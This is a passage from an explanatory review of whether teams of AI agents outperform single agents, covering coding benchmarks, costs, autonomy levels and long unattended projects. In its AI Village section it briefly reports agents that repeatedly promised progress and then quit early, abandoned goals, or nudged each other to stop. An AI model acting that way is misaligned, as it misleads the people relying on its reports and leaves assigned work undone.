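Jwalapuram and colleagues often found little division of labour inside the generated systems. The AFlow framework searches possible workflows for the best one. In 7 of 14 cases, the workflow it selected asked the same question three times and chose among the answers, which is nearly the same as the simple alternative. DyLAN gives its agents different expert roles, such as physicist, chemist and biologist, but with GPT-5 the agents agreed immediately on more than 90% of questions. In a separate check on the science questions, a team of identical general assistants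 scored 54.4% and the team of experts scored 53.4%.

These results are therefore better evidence of how badly current frameworks design teams than of what good decomposition can achieve, since asking several agents the same question doesn't test whether splitting the question helps.

### A decomposition written by experts

Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote the stock-trading problems so that a team could naturally divide the work. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. In one example, every investor has sold Nvidia shares short and still has to buy them back. The task is to find which investor could have done so earliest at a price low enough to make an overall profit of at least 1%.

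To answer the question, a model has to find each investor's trades, calculate the profit so far, work out the highest price the investor could pay and look for dates when the shares were cheap enough. For each investor, these steps have to happen in order, but one investor's calculation doesn't depend on another's until the final comparison.

In the expert design, one agent reads the problem and records the investors' names, the profit target and the rule for choosing the winner. For each investor, an extraction agent finds the relevant dates and prices, and a calculation agent receives only those figures and works out the acceptable price. An ordinary program runs the investors' calculations in parallel, passes results between the agents and compares the final dates.

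With GPT-5, this design raised accuracy from the vote's 57.0% to 96.5% and raised the cost from $478 to $555. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 36.1% and the cost fell by almost two-thirds. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, accuracy barely changed, from 22.1% to 22.6%, because a good plan couldn't make up for the agents' repeated mistakes in finding figures and calculating.

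The gain with GPT-5 is too large to attribute to chance or to spending 16% more, but the experiment doesn't show that the separate agents caused it. The same researchers wrote the problems and the solution, so they knew every step in advance. They did not test a single agent given the same list of steps and the same program for the final comparison. They estimate that the problems average only about 4,300 tokens, so a long context is unlikely to have been the single agent's main difficulty. The list of steps may account for much of the improvement.

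The orchestrator was a program, as in Santos's VAT pilot, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI orchestrator could find this decomposition itself. MAS-Orchestra, which has a trained orchestrator, gained only 6 points on the same problems.

### Good and bad places to split a task

The same stock-trading problem could be split badly, with one agent collecting every trade, another collecting every price, and a third doing all the calculations. The third agent would need nearly everything the other two had found, and it couldn't start until both had finished. Dividing the work by investor avoids this, because each calculation needs only a few trades and the prices of a few shares. It is usually best to split a task where little information has to pass between the parts.

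The form of that information matters too. The expert design passes on exact prices and dates, which lose almost nothing in a handoff. But an agent that has explored a large program to find a bug may have learned dozens of details that affect the repair, and it can't easily tell which ones the next agent will need. This may be one reason teams did slightly worse than single agents on software repair. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

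Each part also has to be big enough to justify the handoff. Researching a company's filings can take many searches, while looking up a crafting recipe takes one. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. For n agents, they estimate it as

T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. It fits averages over several kinds of team, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests splitting a task more finely can quickly increase the number of turns. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and decentralised teams running on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer.

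Finally, a team has to combine its agents' results. Joining several reports may be enough for a financial question with many parts, but a web search for one obscure fact needs a single answer, so the team needs a way to decide which agent is right. The independent teams had none, which may explain why they scored about a third lower than the single agent on web research but higher on financial analysis.

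It is less clear whether the strongest model should lead the team or do the subagents' work. Anthropic had its larger model lead the research team. Kim and colleagues tried both arrangements on web research, using a pair of models from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all three pairs did better when the subagents used the stronger model. The differences were only two to five points on 100 tasks, so they could be due to chance. If they hold up, they would suggest that the quality of the searching matters more than that of the plan on such tasks.

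## Does the advantage last as single agents improve?

The 45% threshold implies that teams should become less useful as single agents get stronger. Kim and colleagues make this point in the title of their study's journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. But in newer programming tests, the gain from using a team almost vanished on some tasks as models improved and grew on others.

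### Codex with and without subagents

Lyu and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex build entire programs for 30 randomly drawn tasks from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo gives the agent a written specification of a Python library. ProgramBench gives it a program's documentation and a working copy of the program, the reference program, which the agent can run but not take apart. The score is the share of tests that the new code passes. The agent can't see these tests, so it has to judge for itself when it has finished.

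One version of Codex worked alone. In the other, the main agent could choose to delegate parts of the task, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it typically started 7 to 10 subagents. Each version ran until the agent declared the task complete or four hours had passed.

| Benchmark and model | Single agent | Team | Single agent's cost | Team's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
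| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

The teams gained 1 to 5 points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. All the costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they reflect how many tokens each system used rather than what a customer would have paid.

These gains are small compared with the random variation. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one task, hush, where the single agent scored 13.0% and the team 87.7%. The median gain was 1.5 points.

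At equal cost, the single agent did as well as the team or better. After spending $3 on an NL2Repo task, for example, the single agent passed an average of 67.1% of the tests and the team passed 31.5%. When Lyu and colleagues used the less expensive GPT-5.6 Luna for the subagents, the teams scored over two points below the single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more.

Teams did produce working code sooner on NL2Repo. They passed 47.2% of the tests after five minutes, against 16.9% for the single agent, because the tests check each module separately. The GPT-5.6 Sol team had no early lead on ProgramBench because its tests run the whole program, which can't work until the main agent has connected the modules.

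### Checking the work before stopping

On ProgramBench, the teams gained more on hard tasks, so Lyu and colleagues studied 16 of these in more detail. One, atlas, requires the agent to rebuild a tool for managing database structure. The table shows the average scores on atlas.

| Model | Single agent | Single agent with one added sentence | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47% | 75% | 77% |
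| GPT-6 Sol | 70% | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 88% | 90% |

The added sentence was an instruction to try every command, option and input format of the reference program before writing any code, and to record the results. A second, shorter instruction was to check all the recorded behaviour before finishing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, these instructions brought the single agent almost level with the team, at $3.80 per run compared with $31 for the team.

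In the GPT-5.6 Sol runs on atlas, the team's subagents only investigated the reference program, and the main agent wrote all of the final code. The team's gain therefore came from more investigation, which a single agent could also do.

Without the sentence, single agents tended to stop too early. Lyu and colleagues read 17 single-agent runs with GPT-5.6 Sol on seven hard tasks. In every run, the agent stopped soon after one of its own checks passed. Those checks were often narrow. On skeema, another database tool, the agent never tested its program against a working database.

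However, Atlas is an unusually favourable example. Across the hard tasks, adding the sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 6.7 points and cost 50% more, while using a team raised it by 8.8 points and cost 275% more. The median gains were 1.3 and 4.9 points, so the sentence recovered much less of the team's advantage on a typical task.

The sentence also stopped helping as the models improved. It raised the average score by 0.8 points with GPT-6 Sol and lowered it by 1.5 with GPT-6.1 Sol. A single GPT-6.1 Sol agent already worked for 67 minutes on average before stopping, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence didn't help in a different harness. Like most real projects, NL2Repo has no reference program to copy, so Lyu and colleagues told the agent to check every example in the specification instead, and it did worse on all four tasks they tried.

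In tests on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found a similar role for investigation in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. Teams using GPT-5.6 Sol beat a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. A team that delegated only planning, which here mostly meant exploring the reference program, did as well as one that also delegated coding and testing, and cost half as much.

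Cheap explorers also helped. A team with Sol as the lead and Luna as the explorers achieved 47.5% of an all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of the added cost. But when the Luna agents wrote code, the team did worse than Sol alone.

### Starting again with a fresh context

To rule out early stopping as the explanation for a team's advantage, Lyu and colleagues ran much longer tests on three hard tasks: delta, which displays differences between files; lightningcss, which compresses web style sheets; and solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity. Whenever an agent in either system stopped, they told it to continue.

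The single agent could work for up to 20 hours. Teams normally had four, because they spent several times as much per hour, but one team worked on delta for 8.5 hours. The main agent also had stronger instructions to delegate and to give each subagent its own module. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Task | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| delta | 75.2% after 20 hours, $260 | 91.5% after 8.5 hours, $1,201 |
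| lightningcss | 77.1% after 18.2 hours, $435 | 77.7% after 4 hours, $269 |
| solar | 66.4% after 8.4 hours, $128 | 46.0% after 4 hours, $73 |

On delta, the team was ahead even at equal cost, with 84.0% after spending $260.

To test whether the subagents' fresh contexts might explain such a lead, Lyu and colleagues took the single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours, when it was improving slowly, and continued the work in two ways. In one, the agent kept its old conversation, which Codex shortened automatically when it became too long. In the other, a new agent with an empty conversation took over the code every three hours.

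The fresh agents led those with the old conversation during the first hour on all three tasks, with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The lead was usually small, and the two groups mostly ended with similar scores. On delta with GPT-6.1 Sol, however, the fresh agents finished clearly higher. In its first hour, the agent with the old conversation spent 52 of its 55 comparisons with the reference program on syntax highlighting and gained no tests. Only one of the 173 failing tests concerned highlighting of that kind. The fresh agents reread the manual, tried other features, and gained 19 and 48 tests in their two runs.

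This differs from the context degradation in Anchan and Sen's model, because the agent on delta kept working on something that hardly affected the score. Clearing the context can help with both problems.

Lyu and colleagues also gave the same half-finished code to a new team. The team improved the code sooner than the chain of fresh agents did, but its results were no better at equal cost. This fits Anchan and Sen's argument that a single agent can clear its context instead of delegating.

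### Modular code, and how it broke

Lyu and colleagues think the structure of the code might explain the team's lead on delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, which fresh contexts did not explain. The single agent put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team wrote 22 files, none with more than 12% of the code. Smaller modules are usually easier to change without affecting the rest of a program.

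This explanation is more tentative because Lyu and colleagues only observed the difference in structure. The pattern is suggestive but inconsistent across tasks. On lightningcss with GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent also wrote one file but finished about level with the team. In separate four-hour runs on delta, telling a single agent to divide its work into modules accounted for at most 3.5 points of the team's 13.8-point lead. Newer single agents also write more modular code without help. In the long runs, the median number of files at equal cost rose from one with GPT-5.6 Sol to 21 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

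Dividing a program among agents can also break it. On solar, the main agent added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern that occurs in every import line. It then ran 27 tests but missed the error because they all used one-line programs. This error and a second faulty check help explain the team's poor score, but two more runs without such large failures still ended at 54% and 57%, below the single agent's late scores of 63% to 65%.

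The problem on lua, an interpreter for the Lua programming language, was a gap between modules. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a different subagent. Two of the libraries needed the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide access to it. The team scored 90.1% after two hours, and a single agent scored 94.5% after four. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed, 69 depended on that access.

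Newer models made such mistakes too. On quinn, a networking library, one of GPT-6.1 Sol's subagents added a module that made every client call wait 30 seconds. The team scored 68.4%, while the single agent scored 96.7%.

### Paying for a team or for more reasoning

A user who wants a better result can also pay for a single agent to reason for longer. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares this option with agent teams on building 50 web applications from product descriptions. Other AI agents then tested each finished application in a browser.

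GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each worked both alone and as a team leader, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. A leader could have up to five subagents at once. Each setup ran once, and the table gives average scores, average costs and median times.

| Model and effort | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 min | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 min | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 min |
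| Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 min | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 min |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 min | 93.2%, $122, 174 min |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Only the 7.3-point gain with GPT-6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 12.4 points), and it would remain so after a standard correction for four comparisons. The interval for Opus 5.5 at maximum effort runs from −1.4 to 8.3 points, so the test can't rule out a useful gain there, though it would be expensive.

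Even the significant gain may have come from spending more. Raising a single GPT-6 Sol agent from medium to maximum effort added 11.4 points to its score and $3.60 to its cost. If the score rose linearly with cost between those two settings, a single agent would reach about 83.5% at the team's cost of $3.07, slightly below the team's 84.9%. Vals AI did not test an intermediate setting, so the real figure could be higher or lower. The team did have a clear advantage in speed, finishing in about a third of the time the maximum-effort agent took.

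Choosing a better model was more effective than adding subagents. A single Opus 5.5 agent at medium effort scored slightly higher than the best GPT-6 Sol team and cost less than half as much.

The two models also organised their teams differently, although they had the same instructions. GPT-6 Sol split the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus 5.5 usually began by writing down how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. This planning could prevent a gap like the one on lua, but working in waves gives up much of the time saved by parallel work. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5's team took more than twice as long as its single agent.

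Most of the additional cost came from rereading, because each subagent has its own copy of the specification and its own record of work, and the model has to process both at every step. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

### Anthropic's advice to use fewer subagents

Companies that build their own agents have also created subagents they may no longer need. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) recommends folding many such subagents into the main agent, mainly routers (which decide where to send a request), planners, and specialists in one subject.

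The replacement is a single agent with "skills", packages of instructions and tools that it loads only when a task needs them. A customer-service agent might load the refund rules when someone asks for a refund, whereas an older design would pass the message to a refund subagent. The single agent keeps the whole conversation, and its context doesn't fill up with rules for other requests.

Anthropic reports that this design frequently produced better results than a team of specialists or one agent with all its instructions in a single prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay. One company had about a dozen specialists behind its customer-facing agent, which slowed responses and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. Anthropic thinks many of these teams of specialists copy the company's organisation chart, with one subagent per department, and compensate for weaknesses that current models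 no longer have.

Anthropic still recommends subagents when a single agent's performance measurably declines as its context fills up, or when tasks can run in parallel in separate contexts that the system can then discard. Subagents can also help when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. Anthropic considers them effective for checking work and for giving different parts of a system different permissions.

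This is useful practical advice, but the evidence is hard to assess. It comes from Anthropic's work with unnamed customers, so outsiders can't check how carefully those customers built their original teams of agents or whether their tasks were typical. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the new design has fewer agents and a better way of managing instructions.

### A crutch, or a tool for harder tasks?

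These results could mean that subagents make up for a model that checks too little, loses track of a long task or can't plan well, and that they will become unnecessary as models learn to do these things alone. The results could also mean that, as models improve, teams stop helping on tasks that a single agent has mastered and start helping on harder ones.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) supports the first reading. It compares a single agent with a planner-executor pair on business software tasks. The pair helped mostly on harder tasks, and the benefit shrank with more capable models. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team built on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.0% on GAIA, a test that requires research and tool use. A single agent with four times as many parameters scored about the same.

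But weaker models don't always benefit from a team. In Samway and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 teams scored no higher than a single Haiku agent and cost about twice as much. Yang and Shi found no clear relationship in customer service between a single agent's ability and the gain from a team, although their data couldn't rule out a steep decline in the gain as ability rises. A weak model may also lack the skill to lead a team or work in one.

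The best evidence on successive models comes from the 16 hard tasks of Lyu and colleagues. The average gain from using a team fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. This suggests that stronger models need a team less, though the fault on one task, quinn, accounts for much of the fall. Without quinn, the average gain drops only from 8.1 points with the oldest model to 4.9 with the newest.

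The average also hides opposite trends. The next table groups tasks by how well a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent did and gives the team's median gain in percentage points, calculated from per-task scores.

| Single GPT-6.1 Sol agent's score | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 7 | 17.0 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| 60% to 80% | 7 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Below 40% | 2 | 2.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |

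The gain from using multiple agents almost disappeared on the tasks that a single agent now does well, including atlas. It grew on five of the seven tasks of intermediate difficulty, including solar, but fell slightly on the other two, including delta. It stayed close to zero on the two hardest tasks. We would expect this pattern if the range of difficulty where multiple agents help shifts toward harder tasks as single agents improve.

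Grouping tasks this way exaggerates the pattern somewhat. Most tasks had only one run per setup with the newer models, so one unlucky single-agent run could make a task look harder and the team's gain look larger. But the ten hard tasks from the original random draw show the same trend without grouping, with a median gain that rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points.

On atlas and three other hard tasks that Lyu and colleagues examined closely, GPT-5.6 Sol started 7 to 20 subagents per run, but these subagents contributed nothing to the final code. GPT-6.1 Sol started 3 to 5, and they wrote 42% to 72% of the final code. Better models may therefore make better teams as well as better single agents.

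A smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5 fits this pattern. On seven of ten ProgramBench tasks, the team and the single agent scored within two points of each other. On the other three (delta, solar and lightningcss), the team scored 13 to 19 points higher but cost 2.6 to 5.2 times as much. On delta and solar, a single agent given four hours had about the same average score as the team given two.

Samway and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the largest gains on easy tasks. Their agents used medium reasoning effort, while Lyu and colleagues used a higher setting for these tests. A single agent using less effort may leave more room for improvement on easy tasks, and the hardest tasks may be too hard for both the single agent and the team. Vals AI's results with GPT-6 Sol are consistent with this, since the team's gain was much larger at medium effort than at maximum. Neither study varied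 effort and difficulty together, so this explanation is untested.

Even if the useful range moves to harder tasks, delegation may not be the only way to get the gain. In the long runs with GPT-6.1 Sol, the team beat a single agent at equal cost by 10.3 points on delta and 1.4 on lightningcss, but trailed it by 6.7 on solar. The lead on delta disappeared when the single agent could start a new conversation. For $153, the team reached 90.1%, and two chains of fresh agents reached 91.7% and 89.3%. A single agent that kept its old conversation reached 82.5%.

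## Does delegation let the whole system work longer without people?

A team that costs three times as much as a single agent might still be worth the money if it needed less supervision. Builders have reported that big teams, in one case about 10,000 agents, worked on long projects largely unattended. But people did more in these projects than the headline figures reflect, and none of the builders ran a controlled comparison with a single agent.

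### Measuring independence from people

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays. They illustrate all five levels with the same example, in which a user requests a report on the economic impact of generative AI from a capable model that can browse the web and run code.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
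|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share out the tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice, and the user can request changes but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action confirmed |
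| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read the logs or switch it off |

The model and its tools are the same in every row, so autonomy is partly a design choice and differs from capability. A model that could write the whole report alone has low autonomy if its software requires a person's approval before each step. Even an agent that can only use a calculator is highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised.

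Adding subagents doesn't by itself change a system's level of autonomy. An orchestrator that needs a person to approve its plan has to wait for that approval, however many subagents it will then start. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* treats orchestration as a separate axis, from one agent to an orchestrator that works through a backlog while people step in only when something fails. The top of that axis combines two properties, using multiple agents and working without supervision, because a single agent could also work through a backlog unsupervised.

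Another measure is the share of consequential decisions that a human must approve. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems for chemistry. At the lowest level, a person or a fixed workflow controls every consequential step. At successively higher levels, the system can complete a cycle of calculations, then physical experiments, and finally a research agenda without mandatory human intervention.

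Importantly, this measure counts only consequential decisions. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls and a person must approve the four that are purchases, or 4% of the calls. If a team makes 400 calls to buy the same four things, the person approves only 1% of the calls but still controls every purchase.

The length of unattended work is easier to record, but it is a misleading measure when agents work in parallel. If four agents evenly divide a job that would take one agent eight hours, they finish in two, so the team seems less autonomous than the single agent. Adding up the agents' hours can make the team seem too autonomous. A hundred agents that each work for six minutes accumulate ten hours, although their user was away for only six minutes.

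Feng and colleagues propose measuring the help an agent needs instead, in an "assisted evaluation." The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The least help the agent needs to reach the threshold determines its level. Evaluators could use this method to compare a team with a single agent, but Feng and colleagues only sketch the procedure and report no results.

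### What usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions in Claude Code and 998,481 tool calls by software that other developers built on Claude. In Claude Code, it measures the length of each turn, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements may all have contributed.

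As users gained experience, they also apparently moved from approving each action to watching Claude Code and stepping in when necessary. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. In the sample of tool calls from other developers, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. These shares are upper limits because Claude classified the calls and sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

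None of these figures separates single agents from teams. Anthropic can't reliably link other developers' requests into sessions, so it can't tell which came from the same system. It can link them in Claude Code, but it did not report results separately for sessions with and without subagents. It notes that subagents tend to shorten turns by doing more work at once. The data therefore show that people are giving agents more freedom, but not whether delegation contributed to this.

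### A C compiler from 16 agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes one of the best-known long projects. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

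The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still depends on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off.

The team had no orchestrator. Each agent usually picked the next obvious problem and reserved it by writing a small file in a shared folder. When a session ended, a script started another in a fresh environment.

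This script explains much of the project's length. Claude Code normally does part of a long job and then waits for its user. Carlini's script removed that wait, and it would do the same for a single agent. The average session lasted less than three hours, even assuming all 16 agents ran around the clock. Carlini used several agents because they could debug different problems at once and specialise, not because they would need less help.

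Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback that let the agents judge their progress. He wrote new tests after seeing what the agents got wrong, and gave some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic tests for each change.

Carlini's most important intervention came when the agents started to compile the Linux kernel. Until then, they had worked on separate failing tests or separate small programs. The kernel was one large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. The 16 agents failed to find a way to decompose the task, so Carlini did it for them. He wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in one or more of the randomly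 selected files. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files.

He was therefore more than an observer in Feng and colleagues' sense, although he didn't approve individual steps. He doesn't report how many times he intervened, so we can't say how long the agents worked without intervention. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, was generally impressed with the code. One of the main points of his review, as summarized in *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), is that automating implementation makes design and stewardship more important.

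### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the best-known open problems in mathematics, with a $1 million prize, was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 agents completed the proof 88 hours after the project's first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting it into a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify.

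People made several important decisions. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems and gave different versions of each to separate groups of agents. They also tried easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts.

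They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through. Later, they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance.

In this search, people did the orchestrator's jobs of choosing targets, allocating agents and passing on results, with some help from Codex. OpenAI doesn't explain how the agents within a group divided their work. The 88 hours cover the whole search, including the times when researchers stepped in. The agents may have worked alone for most of it, but OpenAI doesn't report how often researchers intervened.

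The number of agents clearly mattered for speed. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, their combined working time would have been about 100 years. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The origin of the starting idea is also disputed. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that it later traced to two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI models to solve a version of the Euler problem with a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI's proof also used such a force, because almost nobody else was pursuing that approach. He had also put drafts of the pair's work into Codex.

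OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown added that the model had no live web access, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. The company first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

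Even by OpenAI's account, the agents did not start from scratch. The rumour prompted the attempt, and Quanta Magazine reports that both efforts relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. If the model had also learned from Buckmaster's drafts, the agents would have started closer to the answer, and the result would be weaker evidence of what they can discover alone. The amount of supervision they had during the search would be the same.

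### The AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents built on models from different companies pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer, and they coordinate mainly through a group chat, without a designated orchestrator. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers 16 goals, which the agents worked on for 20 to 80 hours each.

| Months of 2025 | Agents | Hours per day | Human part | Results |
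|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | 4 | 2 | People could join the chat for most of the period | $2,000 for charity and an event with 23 people |
| July to September | 7 | 3 | New goals, and help when agents gave up or had serious technical problems | 39 participants for an experiment that lacked a control condition |
| October to December | 10 | 4–5 | New goals and new rules, such as a ban on unsolicited messages | A website for checking eligibility for benefits, and a blog with 98 subscribers |

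The project's organisers rarely intervene. When the agents ran for 20 hours a week, they typically received one message at the start of a goal and one to four steering messages a week, according to the AI Village blog, or about one steering message for every 5 to 20 hours of work. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* later describes 27 agents running for eight hours a day. But people set the schedule, partly according to funding, so longer hours don't show that the agents have become more independent.

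More autonomy did not always bring better results. In a second charity fundraiser a year later, the agents had stronger models and no people in their chat, but they raised only $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes this mainly to a smaller audience, since viewers had given most of the money the first time. The two fundraisers differed in too many ways to measure how much the human help had contributed.

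Of these three cases, only the Village includes a comparison with a single agent. In a few experiments, one agent pursued a Village goal alone, and Tekofsky found that it was typically about as effective as the whole group. She gives no numbers and doesn't say which goals these were, so this is only weak evidence that many agents weren't necessary for long, lightly supervised work.

### What kept the agents working

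Several things other than delegation can lengthen a run. One is an instruction or script that restarts an agent whenever it stops. Such an instruction kept Lyu and colleagues' single agent working for up to 20 hours. A restart can also give the agent a fresh context, as it did with Carlini's script.

Stronger models help too. When Carlini tried the same project with earlier Claude models, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. In the Village, OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets, while the later GPT-5.2 has not. Other things besides the model changed in both projects, but in Lyu and colleagues' tests, a newer model working alone also lasted about twice as long before stopping as an older one.

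Automatic checking may matter even more, because an agent that can't tell whether its last step worked can't continue for long without a person. Carlini warns that agents will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect. Lean similarly checked the Navier–Stokes proof, but only at the end, and people still had to confirm that it had checked the intended statement.

Goals such as reducing global poverty have no test of this kind. Kozobarich describes Village agents that kept adding to a plan until it was unworkable, and others that stopped too soon. One agent repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. The Village eventually needed an automatic reminder for idle agents.

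Agents can sometimes do for each other what a supervisor would otherwise have to do. Village agents reminded each other to avoid going in circles and to check where a bug came from. But they could also prompt each other to stop sooner. Kozobarich reports that once one agent announced it was finishing for the day, others tended to do the same.

Anthropic's data on why Claude Code stops give a rough idea of how often another agent could respond in place of the user. Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 21% of stops were to collect diagnostic information or test results. An orchestrator could often handle both for a subagent. A further 36% were to clarify a vague request, get missing credentials or ask for approval. An orchestrator can settle these only if the user has already given it the necessary information or authority,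 and a single agent with the same information or authority wouldn't need to stop either.

A direct test would put a team and a single agent through the assisted evaluation, each with a person on standby, under controls like those Kim and colleagues used. If both solved 80% of the tasks, but the single agent needed help nine times and the team three, delegation would have made the system more autonomous. If the team also needed help nine times but finished sooner, delegation would have saved time without increasing autonomy.

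## How much freedom does each agent keep?

Dividing work among agents can reduce each agent's freedom without making the system need more help from people. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) built an AI compliance analyst for a bank both as a single agent and as a team of agents. The single agent handles a customer's case from first contact to final decision, and its instructions include the warning that "no one reviews your work before it takes effect". In the team version, an orchestrator decides the case, also without a person's approval. The subagents have much less discretion than the single agent. Each has one assignment and a few tools, and must leave anything else to "whoever assigned this to you".

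Tight limits on individual agents can make the whole system more autonomous. A user may want to approve every command from an agent that can delete files, but has little reason to supervise one that can only read them. Several read-only agents could therefore search a large codebase overnight without supervision. The orchestrator, or whoever wrote the rules, makes the decisions that these agents no longer can.

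### Settings that limit a subagent

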